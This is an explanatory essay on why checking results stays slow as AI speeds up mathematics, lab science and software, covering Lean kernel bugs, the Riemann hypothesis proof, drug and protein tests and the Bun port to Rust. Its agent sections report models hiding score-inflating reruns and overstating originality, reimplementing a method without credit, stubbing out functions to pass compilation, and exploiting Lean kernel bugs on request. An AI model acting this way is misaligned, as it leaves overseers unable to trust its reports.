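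The third question arises because authors can introduce their own definitions and names. Code might appear to prove the Riemann hypothesis when the name "RiemannHypothesis" refers to something easier. To rule this out, someone writes a short challenge file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem without a proof. A program called Comparator then checks whether the theorem in the large codebase matches that statement exactly, including every definition behind it, and whether the proof uses only the permitted axioms. In November, Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run all of these tests on many of OpenAI's results, although there was no reason to expect them to fail.

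### The bug in Lean's kernel

The last question became urgent on 25 July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even and tripled and increased by one when odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a separately written checker.

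*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the bug to how Lean's kernel handled some type definitions. Lean users can define a type by listing the ways to build its objects. A tree, for example, can be a node with a list of smaller trees attached. This definition is called nested because it refers to lists of the type it defines, and the kernel translates it into a simpler form before checking it. If a nested definition had a parameter that none of its building rules used, the translation dropped the parameter and the kernel never checked it. An invalid expression there could make the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Lean's ordinary input checks would have caught the expression, but a program could bypass them and send the definition straight to the kernel.

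Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small example and reported it on 28 July. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and colleagues had a fix ready an hour later. Nanoda did not have this bug, but the version Kumar used had a different one, which nanoda's developers had fixed a week earlier. The disproof contained an expression in a place the kernel didn't check, written in a form that version of nanoda accepted.

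Two checkers give less protection against a deliberate attack than against an accident. If each checker wrongly accepts one faulty proof in 1,000, independently of the other, only one in a million gets past both. Those odds don't apply to an attacker, who can search for bugs in both checkers and combine them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that AI agents have so far exploited bugs in Lean only when somebody explicitly asked them to. But models have become very good at finding such bugs, and Lean's developers fixed more of them in August and September.

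Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, another proof assistant, doubted that second checkers were worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that the second checker nanoda had caught them all. These mistakes turned up in a search for bugs, not in an attempt to prove a theorem, so they show that a second checker can help but not how often it does.

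The longer-term fix is a checker that comes with its own proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts is true in a standard model of set theory, provided set theory itself is consistent. A bug in the software that compiles con-leche could still make it accept something false, so Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same method. The same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

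### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, states that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The proof was published as 17.4 million lines of Lean with a four-page note. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. First Proof's referees spent an estimated four or five hours on up to 12 pages. At that rate, one person would need about 50 years to referee 250,000 pages.

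On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof by answering Buzzard's four questions, a check that took a day.

| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | It is Mathlib's own statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
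| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a file that imports only Mathlib |
| Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? | Lean's kernel, con-leche, its Rust translation and several other checkers accepted the proof |

Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in one line. For every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exception for 1 is needed because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input. Fukui recounts that an earlier version left out this exception, so its truth depended on the value Lean returned at 1, which nobody had chosen. If that value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.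 David Loeffler and Michael Stoll proved that the value is about −0.98, and Mathlib now excludes the point anyway. Fukui argues that the people who wrote and vetted this line were the theorem's real referees, years before there was a proof.

The definitions also passed a less direct test. Jeffrey Lagarias had shown that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about ordinary whole numbers. If σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, the hypothesis holds exactly when

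σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) ln(Hₙ) for every n ≥ 1

For n = 6, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12 and the right side is about 12.8. Andrew Sutherland of MIT used a formal version of this equivalence to connect Alpöge's theorem to the inequality. A reader who isn't sure that Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly can instead look at the inequality, which involves only divisors, fractions, exponentials and logarithms.

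On the day Alpöge released the code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a different proof of a generalised form of the hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written the 940-page prose proof without AI. According to Torres, the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft, but readers with AI models told Vakil about problems in it within about eight hours of the posting.

### DeMillo and Lipton's objections

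In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton think mathematicians are wrong to rely on checks like these. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof, and that formal verification cannot replace this process. They now apply the argument to Lean, raising objections about specification, regress and utility.

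On specification, they object that a definition can have exceptions nobody has thought of. Euler's formula relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat sides: V − E + F = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hole inside gives 4. Mathematicians took about a century to agree on a definition that excluded such cases. The mismatched statements in OpenAI's release justify the worry. But those mathematicians were working with prose definitions, so readers could disagree about whether a picture frame counted as a polyhedron. A formal definition either includes it or doesn't, so a reader can test the definition on awkward examples.

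Readers don't have to trust the model that found an argument or its translation into Lean, because the kernel checks the finished proof against a statement that people can read. The regress objection holds that they must trust both, as well as the compiler and the kernel, and that any of these may have faults. DeMillo and Lipton also cite the manuscripts OpenAI withdrew, which had no Lean proofs. De Moura traced the Collatz failure to unrelated bugs, whereas DeMillo and Lipton blame blind spots that the two checkers shared.

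The warning about shared libraries is more justified. If a false theorem entered one, anybody could use it to prove anything. Fast rechecking limits this risk. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so after developers repair a kernel, they can rerun every proof and find those that relied on the bug. Rerunning the proofs will not reveal a wrong definition, though.

On utility, DeMillo and Lipton ask what use a proof is if nobody can read it. They think such a proof conveys a single bit, "verified" or "not verified", and teaches no technique that a student could apply elsewhere. That bit can still be valuable. In the 1970s Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime that is always right if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds. Alpöge's code proves the version of the hypothesis that the test needs, so a programmer can now rely on the test without understanding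 the proof.

DeMillo and Lipton propose a test: choose one important result, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone to explain the proof and answer questions. Alpöge, who had admitted to not yet mastering the mathematics around the argument, might well have failed it in November. The proof was still correct, so the test would have measured whether a person understood the proof rather than whether it was right. DeMillo and Lipton also predicted that formal provers would always report failure on truly interesting theorems, but the Riemann hypothesis is a clear counterexample.

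### Formalising mathematics for people to use

Some of the strongest supporters of formalisation share the concern about usefulness. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write that a formal proof is not worth much if nobody uses it, and that a bad formalisation of known results is worse than none. Their example is Maryna Viazovska's theorem on packing spheres in eight dimensions. A team of mathematicians had been formalising it when the start-up Math, Inc. finished first with its own AI system. The team tried to clean up the AI's code, found this harder than starting again, and discarded the code, though they still used AI to write the replacement.

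Avigad and colleagues conclude that mathematicians should formalise everything, but carefully. With a good library of formalised mathematics, models could write formal proofs as they work and discard wrong steps immediately, and people could explore generalisations and connections between fields. They accept that correctness alone matters when a result is in doubt. OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time was mostly incomprehensible in prose, but the Lean version removed most doubt about the result.

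Torres summarises an analysis by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof therefore does not confirm the written argument, which can contain a gap even if the theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid. A reader who wants to reuse a technique from the paper would have to check that part of the written argument by hand or find the technique in the Lean code.

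Mathematicians who formalise their own papers avoid some of these problems because they know what each statement should mean. Mitchell Taylor reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that about ten hours of classes were enough to learn to check whether a model had formalised a paper correctly. In early 2026 Taylor and a co-author formalised two of their joint papers within a month, and more than a dozen colleagues have since formalised their own papers. A long paper on differential equations typically has five or six parts that must fit together at the end. Taylor uses Lean to confirm parts along the way, which makes it less risky to try something ambitious in the rest.

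Ten hours is not much time for someone who will write many papers. But it is only enough to learn to read Lean, and Taylor was checking statements in a familiar field. A referee from outside that field would also have to learn what the definitions should be.

### Understanding the proof afterwards

A short formal proof may also be easier to study than a long one. Five days after Alpöge's release, a rewrite proved the same theorems in 112,827 lines, less than a hundredth of the original length. That is still far more than most mathematicians would read, and Lean code does not explain why an approach works or where else it might apply. Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between what mathematicians have verified and what they understand. Three mathematicians have proposed a public collaboration whose goals include a readable proof of the hypothesis.

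Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, rechecked the original code and began writing a guide to the proof with help from several AI models. The draft of 22 November covers only the zeta function (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). In 265 pages, it derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other claims, none of which it proves outright. According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), anyone with a 64-thread server and 50 gigabytes of memory could by then recheck the whole theorem in under four minutes.

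## Why a plausible hypothesis is cheap and its test is not

A computer can recheck a proof written in Lean because the files contain everything needed to check it. A model can write that a drug reduces liver scarring, and give reasons, in seconds, but the evidence doesn't exist until somebody treats liver cells with the drug and waits for the results.

### From a suggestion to an accepted finding

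Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that Peltz picked two candidates, while Co-Scientist, the company's system of AI agents for proposing hypotheses, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and helped liver cells regenerate.

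The result is encouraging, but five drugs are too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than Peltz. If exactly two of the five work and Co-Scientist picked its three at random, it would pick both working drugs 30% of the time.

Before testing such a suggestion, someone has to decide whether a test is feasible, which involves choosing the cells, the dose, and the measurement that would count as less scarring. A model can do much of this by reading earlier studies. The laboratory then has to obtain the drug and the cells. It can usually buy an existing drug, whereas a chemist would have to make a new molecule first.

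The experiment also needs controls. A drug that poisons the cells could also reduce scarring, so the laboratory has to count the surviving cells. For comparison, it needs some cells that scar without the drug and others that stay healthy. A model can plan these controls in a minute, but somebody has to grow the extra cells, and all the cells need time to respond.

If a drug seems to do nothing to cells in a test, the idea behind it may be wrong, the dose may have been too low, or the cells may have been in poor condition. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on proteins that Claude had designed to attach to 16 targets. One target clumped together under the test conditions, and neither of the two outside laboratories got a usable measurement for any of the 120 proteins designed for it, so the tests did not show whether they work.

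A second laboratory needs to repeat a positive result, and even then the result is about cells in a dish. Only clinical trials can show that the drug helps patients.

| Stage | What more computing can shorten | What it cannot shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Searching earlier studies, choosing doses and measurements | Pilot experiments, if nobody has tried anything similar |
| Materials | Finding suppliers | Making and delivering the materials |
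| Controls | Planning them | Growing the extra cells |
| Running time | Choosing fewer, more informative experiments | The time cells take to grow and respond |
| Ambiguous failure | Listing the possible causes | Repeating the test to find the real one |
| Replication | Writing the protocol, analysing the data | The second laboratory's experiments |
| Clinical trials | Identifying suitable patients | Waiting to see how they do |

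The cancer biology replication project took an average of 197 weeks per paper, 102 of which were spent preparing and running the experiments. Even if planning, analysis and peer review had been instant, the project would have saved less than half the time.

### Google DeepMind's proposals

*Conjecture Machines*, which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls this problem the validation bottleneck. Its best-known example comes from José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, whose team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Before the team published its answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five possible explanations within two days. Its top choice was the team's own explanation, that tails acquired from viruses let the bacteria move between host species.

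Penadés could recognise the right answer immediately only because the team had already done the experiments. A team given the same list without those results would not have known which of the five plausible explanations was right. Google DeepMind argues that the suggestion would have saved the team years, and it might have.

To increase testing capacity, Google DeepMind wants governments and research funders to invest in existing laboratories and let outside researchers rent bench space or machine time. It also wants them to fund automated laboratories, which most institutions can't afford to build alone, and share them the way the US Department of Energy shares the facilities at its national laboratories. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a network of such sites. Google DeepMind has its own laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and pays independent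 scientists to test hypotheses that AI agents helped them develop.

Two of its other proposals, wider access to AI agents and datasets that agents can read easily, would help researchers discard some weak ideas but also add to the backlog of hypotheses to test in the laboratory. More laboratories could run more tests at once, but each test would still take as long, and the essay acknowledges that automation cannot make cells grow faster.

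In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that bringing a new drug to market costs $2.6 billion, and a long-running trend in which the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug doubles about every nine years. Clinical trials are also limited by the need for volunteers, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI could make recruitment harder by producing treatments for ever narrower groups of patients.

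A trial that needs 400 participants and recruits 20 a month takes 20 months to recruit them all. If only a tenth of those patients are suitable for a more targeted drug, recruitment takes 200 months. The targeted drug may have a larger effect, which is easier to detect. If the effect is twice as large, the trial needs only about 100 participants, but recruiting them at two a month still takes about 50 months.

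### How scientists rated AI hypotheses

Laboratories can test only a few of the available hypotheses, so scientists have to judge which ones look promising. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied these judgements by asking researchers to rate AI-generated hypotheses about questions from their own papers.

The study started with 121,640 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Biology made up 68% of them and medicine 20%, and the rest came from social science and chemistry. For each paper, a language model extracted the scientific puzzle, its background and the authors' own hypotheses. The researchers discarded material that revealed the authors' answer. They then gave the puzzle and background to 26 language models and asked for new hypotheses.

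Each author received five of these hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another, and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings. They spent an average of about 15 minutes each, or roughly three minutes per hypothesis. The ratings are expert judgments of plausibility, and the study tested none of the hypotheses in a laboratory.

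When deciding whether to pursue a hypothesis, authors cared most about whether it was likely to be true. In a statistical model of their willingness to pursue hypotheses, probability had a coefficient of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. The preference for probable ideas was strongest in biology and medicine, which Bao and colleagues attribute to the high cost of failed experiments. Highly cited scientists were less willing than others to pursue AI hypotheses, even when both groups rated them equally highly. All the authors knew that AI had written the hypotheses, so the study can't separate their opinion of an idea from their opinion of its source.

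The models hardly ever proposed that an expected effect was absent, for example that a drug thought to reduce scarring does nothing. Authors proposed such a null hypothesis in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. For 90.6% of the papers with a null hypothesis, no model proposed one. Some authors may have already seen preliminary results, unavailable to the models, that pointed to a null. But giving the models longer extracts or web search did not close the gap. A laboratory that takes all its ideas from a model will therefore test almost only claims that an effect exists.

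Bao and colleagues also tested whether software could do the rating. Scores from general-purpose models correlated weakly with the scientists' scores, at 0.35 or less, and clustered in the upper middle of the scale. A model trained on the scientists' ratings did better. Given two biology hypotheses that the same scientist had rated, it picked the one the scientist thought more probable 67% of the time. Such a model could help a laboratory shorten its list, but it was trained to predict experts' opinions, which can be wrong even when the experts agree.

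Predicting the results of experiments would be more useful than proposing hypotheses. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI test called Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected only 21 unpublished results, from seven academics, so a measured accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

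### Nine protein designs for each success

Some biological ideas are cheap enough to test that a low hit rate hardly matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported in November 2026 that the company's general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Another company, Onava, made 322 small proteins from the designs and found that 35 (10.9%) attached to the intended target, according to oaoage's Japanese news report *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

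The success rate varied widely between targets. Eighteen of the 35 successes were for the immune protein IL-17A, and only one was for TrkA. Specialised structure-prediction software also helped choose which designs to test, so the 10.9% is not the success rate of the language models alone.

At that rate, a laboratory has to test about nine designs to find one binder, a protein that attaches to its target. If each test costs $200, each binder costs about $1,840. If the only possible test were a $20 million clinical trial, the same hit rate would mean a cost of about $184 million per success, and the failed trials would expose patients to drugs that don't work.

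A binding test is cheap because it measures one thing. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories that tested Claude's designs, uses surface plasmon resonance. In this method, one protein sits on a metal surface while the other flows past, and the light reflected from the surface changes as they attach. Adaptyv Bio repeated the measurement at five concentrations of the target, without knowing which version of Claude had made each design. In the simplest case, the share of design molecules that are holding a target molecule once the readings settle is

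C / (C + K)

where C is the concentration of the target and K, the dissociation constant, is lower when binding is stronger. If K is 10 nanomolar, half of the design molecules hold a target at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, and 90% do at 90 nanomolar. Measuring at several concentrations lets the laboratory estimate K.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude, using specialised protein-design tools, had hit rates of 22% to 35%, depending on the setup, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. At those rates, a laboratory has to test about three to five designs to find one binder. Because laboratories test many designs side by side, needing fewer of them saves money but little time. Physical testing still takes weeks, according to the article, whatever software produced the designs.

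A test showing that a protein binds its target does not show that it binds nothing else. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* project tested designs against all 127 targets in a set and found designs that bound the intended protein for 115 of them, but it found unintended binding for all 127. In the body, unintended binding may cause side effects or leave too little of the protein to reach its target.

Binding also does not show that the designed protein does anything useful. Some tumours use a protein called PD-L1 to switch off immune cells. A design could stick to a part of PD-L1 that plays no role in this and leave the tumour protected. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports that designs from the research organisation Biohub blocked PD-L1 and restored signalling in immune cells in a laboratory test. Biohub also tested its binders for specificity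 and stability. As oaoage points out, OpenAI's designs still need tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety.

These later tests increase the number of designs needed. If half of all binders are specific, half of those have the intended effect on cells, and a tenth of those prove safe in animals, one candidate for a clinical trial requires 40 binders. At OpenAI's hit rate, finding 40 binders takes nearly 370 designs. Laboratories can afford to test that many because the cheap binding test removes most failures before the expensive tests begin.

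### Weak tests in data analysis and machine learning

When the data already exist, or an experiment runs entirely on a computer, nobody has to wait for cells to grow, but readers still have to judge whether the test was strong enough to support the conclusion.

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two AI agents the same data from a US health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. Both agents could choose which people to include and which other factors to adjust for, as long as an epidemiologist could defend the choices. Here are the agents' results for a difference of 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood serum.

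| Agent's instructions | Change in depression score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Find a relationship | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find no relationship | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

The second analysis was less precise than the first, and its interval includes −0.045, the first agent's estimate. It therefore could not rule out the effect that the first agent found, though Fa and Culjak present these as conflicting conclusions from the same data. A reader who saw only the second analysis's summary, "no evidence of an association", could easily mistake it for evidence that vitamin D makes no difference.

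How much a negative result tells us depends on the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an effect exists, and that the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it doesn't. If the test finds nothing, the probability that there is no effect is

0.475 / (0.475 + 0.5 × (1 − power))

Suppose a hypothesized effect has a 50% chance of being real, and we test for it at a 5% significance level. If the result is negative, the probability that the effect is absent rises to about 90% when the test has 90% power, but only to 54% when it has 20% power, so we learn almost nothing from a negative result in the weaker test.

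AI agents made this mistake in a larger experiment on machine-learning research, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a major conference but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference paper.

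The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, but they dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after quick tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They then presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, objected that a few failed attempts to find a useful signal inside a model did not show that none exists.

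Both reviewers found the papers' prose dense, even after the researchers had asked the agents to make it more readable, so polished writing did not hide the papers' weakness. The agents handled all of the research engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had concealed or misrepresented any. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections during the work, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running a better test.

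Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol, using different software, had similar problems. The study is small partly because each review took days of work by someone who had already spent months on the same question.

In a test by the research group Epoch AI, the models' write-ups made weak results look better. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to invent a training method. The researchers compared the results with those of a recent human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

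Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments, and the lucky runs raised their reported scores. If identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will beat the average by about 1.5 points even when the method has no effect. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only briefly in its write-up and Sol left them out, although both had noted in their reasoning that the reruns would inflate the scores. Both also described their methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all the models' research carefully, which reduces the benefit of using them.

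The newer GPT-6 Astra scored higher, but its training data probably included the human method. The model reimplemented part of that method without crediting it and still did not match the original result.

Epoch AI's researchers could find the reruns because they had full records of what the models did, which outside readers often lack. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents*. They found that code had been released for 83% of the systems, but execution records or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) for only 38%. Without these, a reader can rerun the code but may be unable to tell how many attempts the reported result was chosen from.

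### The A-Lab and self-driving laboratories

A self-driving laboratory tries to speed up the physical part of research. Robots run an experiment, software interprets the measurements and chooses the next experiment, and the cycle repeats day and night. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes new solid materials this way, was an early example of how the interpretation step can go wrong.

In 2023, researchers reported in *Nature* that their A-Lab had made dozens of new materials within days, without human help. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that outside scientists questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims. The researchers later corrected the paper.

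The robots had mixed and heated powders, and the dispute was about what they had made. The A-Lab identifies its products by X-ray diffraction, which uses the angles at which X-rays scatter from a sample to infer how its atoms are arranged. Different materials can produce similar patterns. For instance, a new compound with two metals in a regular arrangement may have a pattern much like that of a known compound in which the same metals are mixed at random. If the software picks the wrong match, a faster laboratory will report more false discoveries.

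The A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs it, thinks speed also improves the questions scientists ask, because people lose interest in an idea when the answer takes three months. The biotechnology company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week on cells and has taken several drug candidates into clinical trials. But using robots to find a drug does not make patients in those trials respond to it any faster.

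The clearest result so far comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the system achieved a 40% reduction in the cost of making a protein without living cells. It ran more than 36,000 reactions over several rounds. People contributed too, and Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, cautions against giving AI all the credit.

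The team chose a protein that glows green, so brightness shows how much of it the reaction has produced. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the best experiment has no single right answer and is hard to verify, so the team wanted a fast, unambiguous signal. The experiment therefore shows that a model and robots can improve a process when a good measurement already exists. But for the liver drugs, researchers would first have to agree on a quick measurement in cells that predicts what happens in patients.

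### Cheap measurements that predict costly ones

When the decisive measurement is slow, a quicker one can sometimes replace it for most samples. Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, propose this for a laboratory that prints metal parts. Measuring tensile strength means pulling a sample until it breaks. Pressing a point into the surface to measure hardness is much quicker, and within one family of alloys harder samples are usually stronger. Their agent would predict strength from hardness and order the tensile test only when the prediction was too uncertain.

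If a hardness test takes 5 minutes, a tensile test takes 2 hours, and only a quarter of the samples need both, testing takes an average of 5 + 0.25 × 120, or 35 minutes per sample, instead of the 120 minutes it would take to give every sample a tensile test. But a sample with hidden pores can have a hard surface and still break early. Hur and Lee warn against relying on hardness in such cases, but an agent that sees a normal reading has no reason to suspect a pore. The laboratory would have to break some randomly chosen samples to find out how often this happens. Hur and Lee are still building their system and have not yet reported results.

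Simulations can also serve as low-cost measurements, and they fail in a similar way when they omit something important. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using them to filter ideas before a real experiment, not to replace it. The strongest language models have become better at noticing when a simulation is wrong. In a test that Jack Clark describes in an AI research newsletter, agents had to work out the thermal properties of an unknown material using a simulator and a few real heating experiments. Sometimes the simulator omitted a physical effect, such as heat escaping through the sides. At their default settings, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 handled these cases reliably. The agents could catch the problem because they had real measurements to compare with the simulation.

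### Experiments designed to refute

Fa and Culjak suggest using agents to attack claims as well as produce them. An agent that can write a persuasive analysis with almost no effort can also look for the analyses most likely to overturn it. Under their proposed standard, a claim based on existing data would count as incomplete until its authors had published their best attempt to refute it, and reviewers could run their own agents against it.

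A system called POPPER automates part of hypothesis testing. Its agents work out what else should be true if a hypothesis is correct, then test those consequences one after another in existing databases. Running many tests normally increases the risk that one succeeds by luck, so POPPER converts each result into an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if there is no real effect. It multiplies the e-values as it goes. If there is no effect and each new test properly accounts for the earlier ones, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. For example, e-values of 2, 3 and 4 multiply to 24, which passes that threshold.

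In a comparison, POPPER validated hypotheses about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates, in a fraction of the time. Its e-values guard against false positives caused by chance, but not against those caused by testing the wrong thing. In one false positive, POPPER found a real statistical association involving a gene in white blood cells and treated it as evidence of regulation that did not exist.

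Telling an agent to refute a claim is also not enough, because an imprecise test will fail to find almost any effect, as the second vitamin D analysis did. A convincing test must be precise enough to detect the claimed effect if it exists. For the liver drugs, a laboratory might remove the molecule a drug is supposed to act on and see whether the drug still prevents scarring. If it does, the proposed explanation is wrong. An agent could suggest that experiment in seconds, but a laboratory would still have to grow the altered cells, and POPPER has so far worked only with existing data.

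## Why engineering checks stay slow after the design is done

Engineers who check a design have to find out whether it meets its specification, whether the specification is right, and who will answer for the design if it fails. Suppose a program calculates drug doses from a patient's weight in pounds, as its specification requires. If the hospital enters weights in kilograms, every patient gets less than half the right dose. Testing the program against its specification would not reveal this error. Finding it requires someone who knows how the hospital records weights and someone responsible for asking.

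Language models have made it much faster to write software and, in some cases, to show that it meets a specification. They have done less to speed up deciding what the specification should be, and they can't take responsibility for the result.

### What a passing test tells us

A software test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 584 years. Programmers therefore test only a small selection of them.

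If a program fails in a share f of its uses, n randomly chosen tests will all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. At a failure rate of three in a million, a million tests would all pass only about 5% of the time, so a million passes are good evidence that the true rate is lower. But suppose a flight control computer is allowed at most one dangerous failure in a billion hours. Showing this to the same standard by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer, and the tests would have to resemble real flights. For systems like this, engineers also have to examine the design and the reasoning behind it.

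### Porting Bun to Rust

Good tests can still let people check a huge change in days. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of model use. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

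The Rust port had a specification from the start, because it was supposed to behave like the Zig version. Bun's developers had written their tests in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run the same tests on both versions. On Linux, the tests make about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the port after every test had passed on all six platforms, and confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

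Besides the tests, two more instances of Claude reviewed each change, with instructions to look for reasons why it was wrong. In one case, the new code called a library function to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing instance caught the error.

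Sumner also had to watch for changes that passed a check without fixing the problem. The first full translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors. When Sumner asked Claude to get the code to compile, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with stubs, which compile but don't do what the original functions did.

Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, where something that had worked before stopped working. One involved a line that both checked an assumption and added a file to a list used for reloading web pages. In Zig, the whole line runs in every build. The Rust version looks almost identical, but the compiler removes it from the builds that users receive, so the file was never added to the list. Another regression came from a placeholder value that reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new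 limit, but a test would have had to create more than 270,000 long names to expose the problem.

The tests had missed errors in the old version too. According to Sumner, the first Rust release fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig release. After merging the port, the team added continuous fuzzing, in which software runs a program on automatically varied inputs and looks for crashes. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 fixes.

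By July the port was in wide use. Willison (2026) searched an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun. Wide use exposes errors that tests miss, and Bun's developers can fix them with an update. Finding errors this way is acceptable for a tool whose worst regressions were crashes and broken page reloads, but engineers can't rely on users to find the errors in a bridge.

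### Code that people have to read

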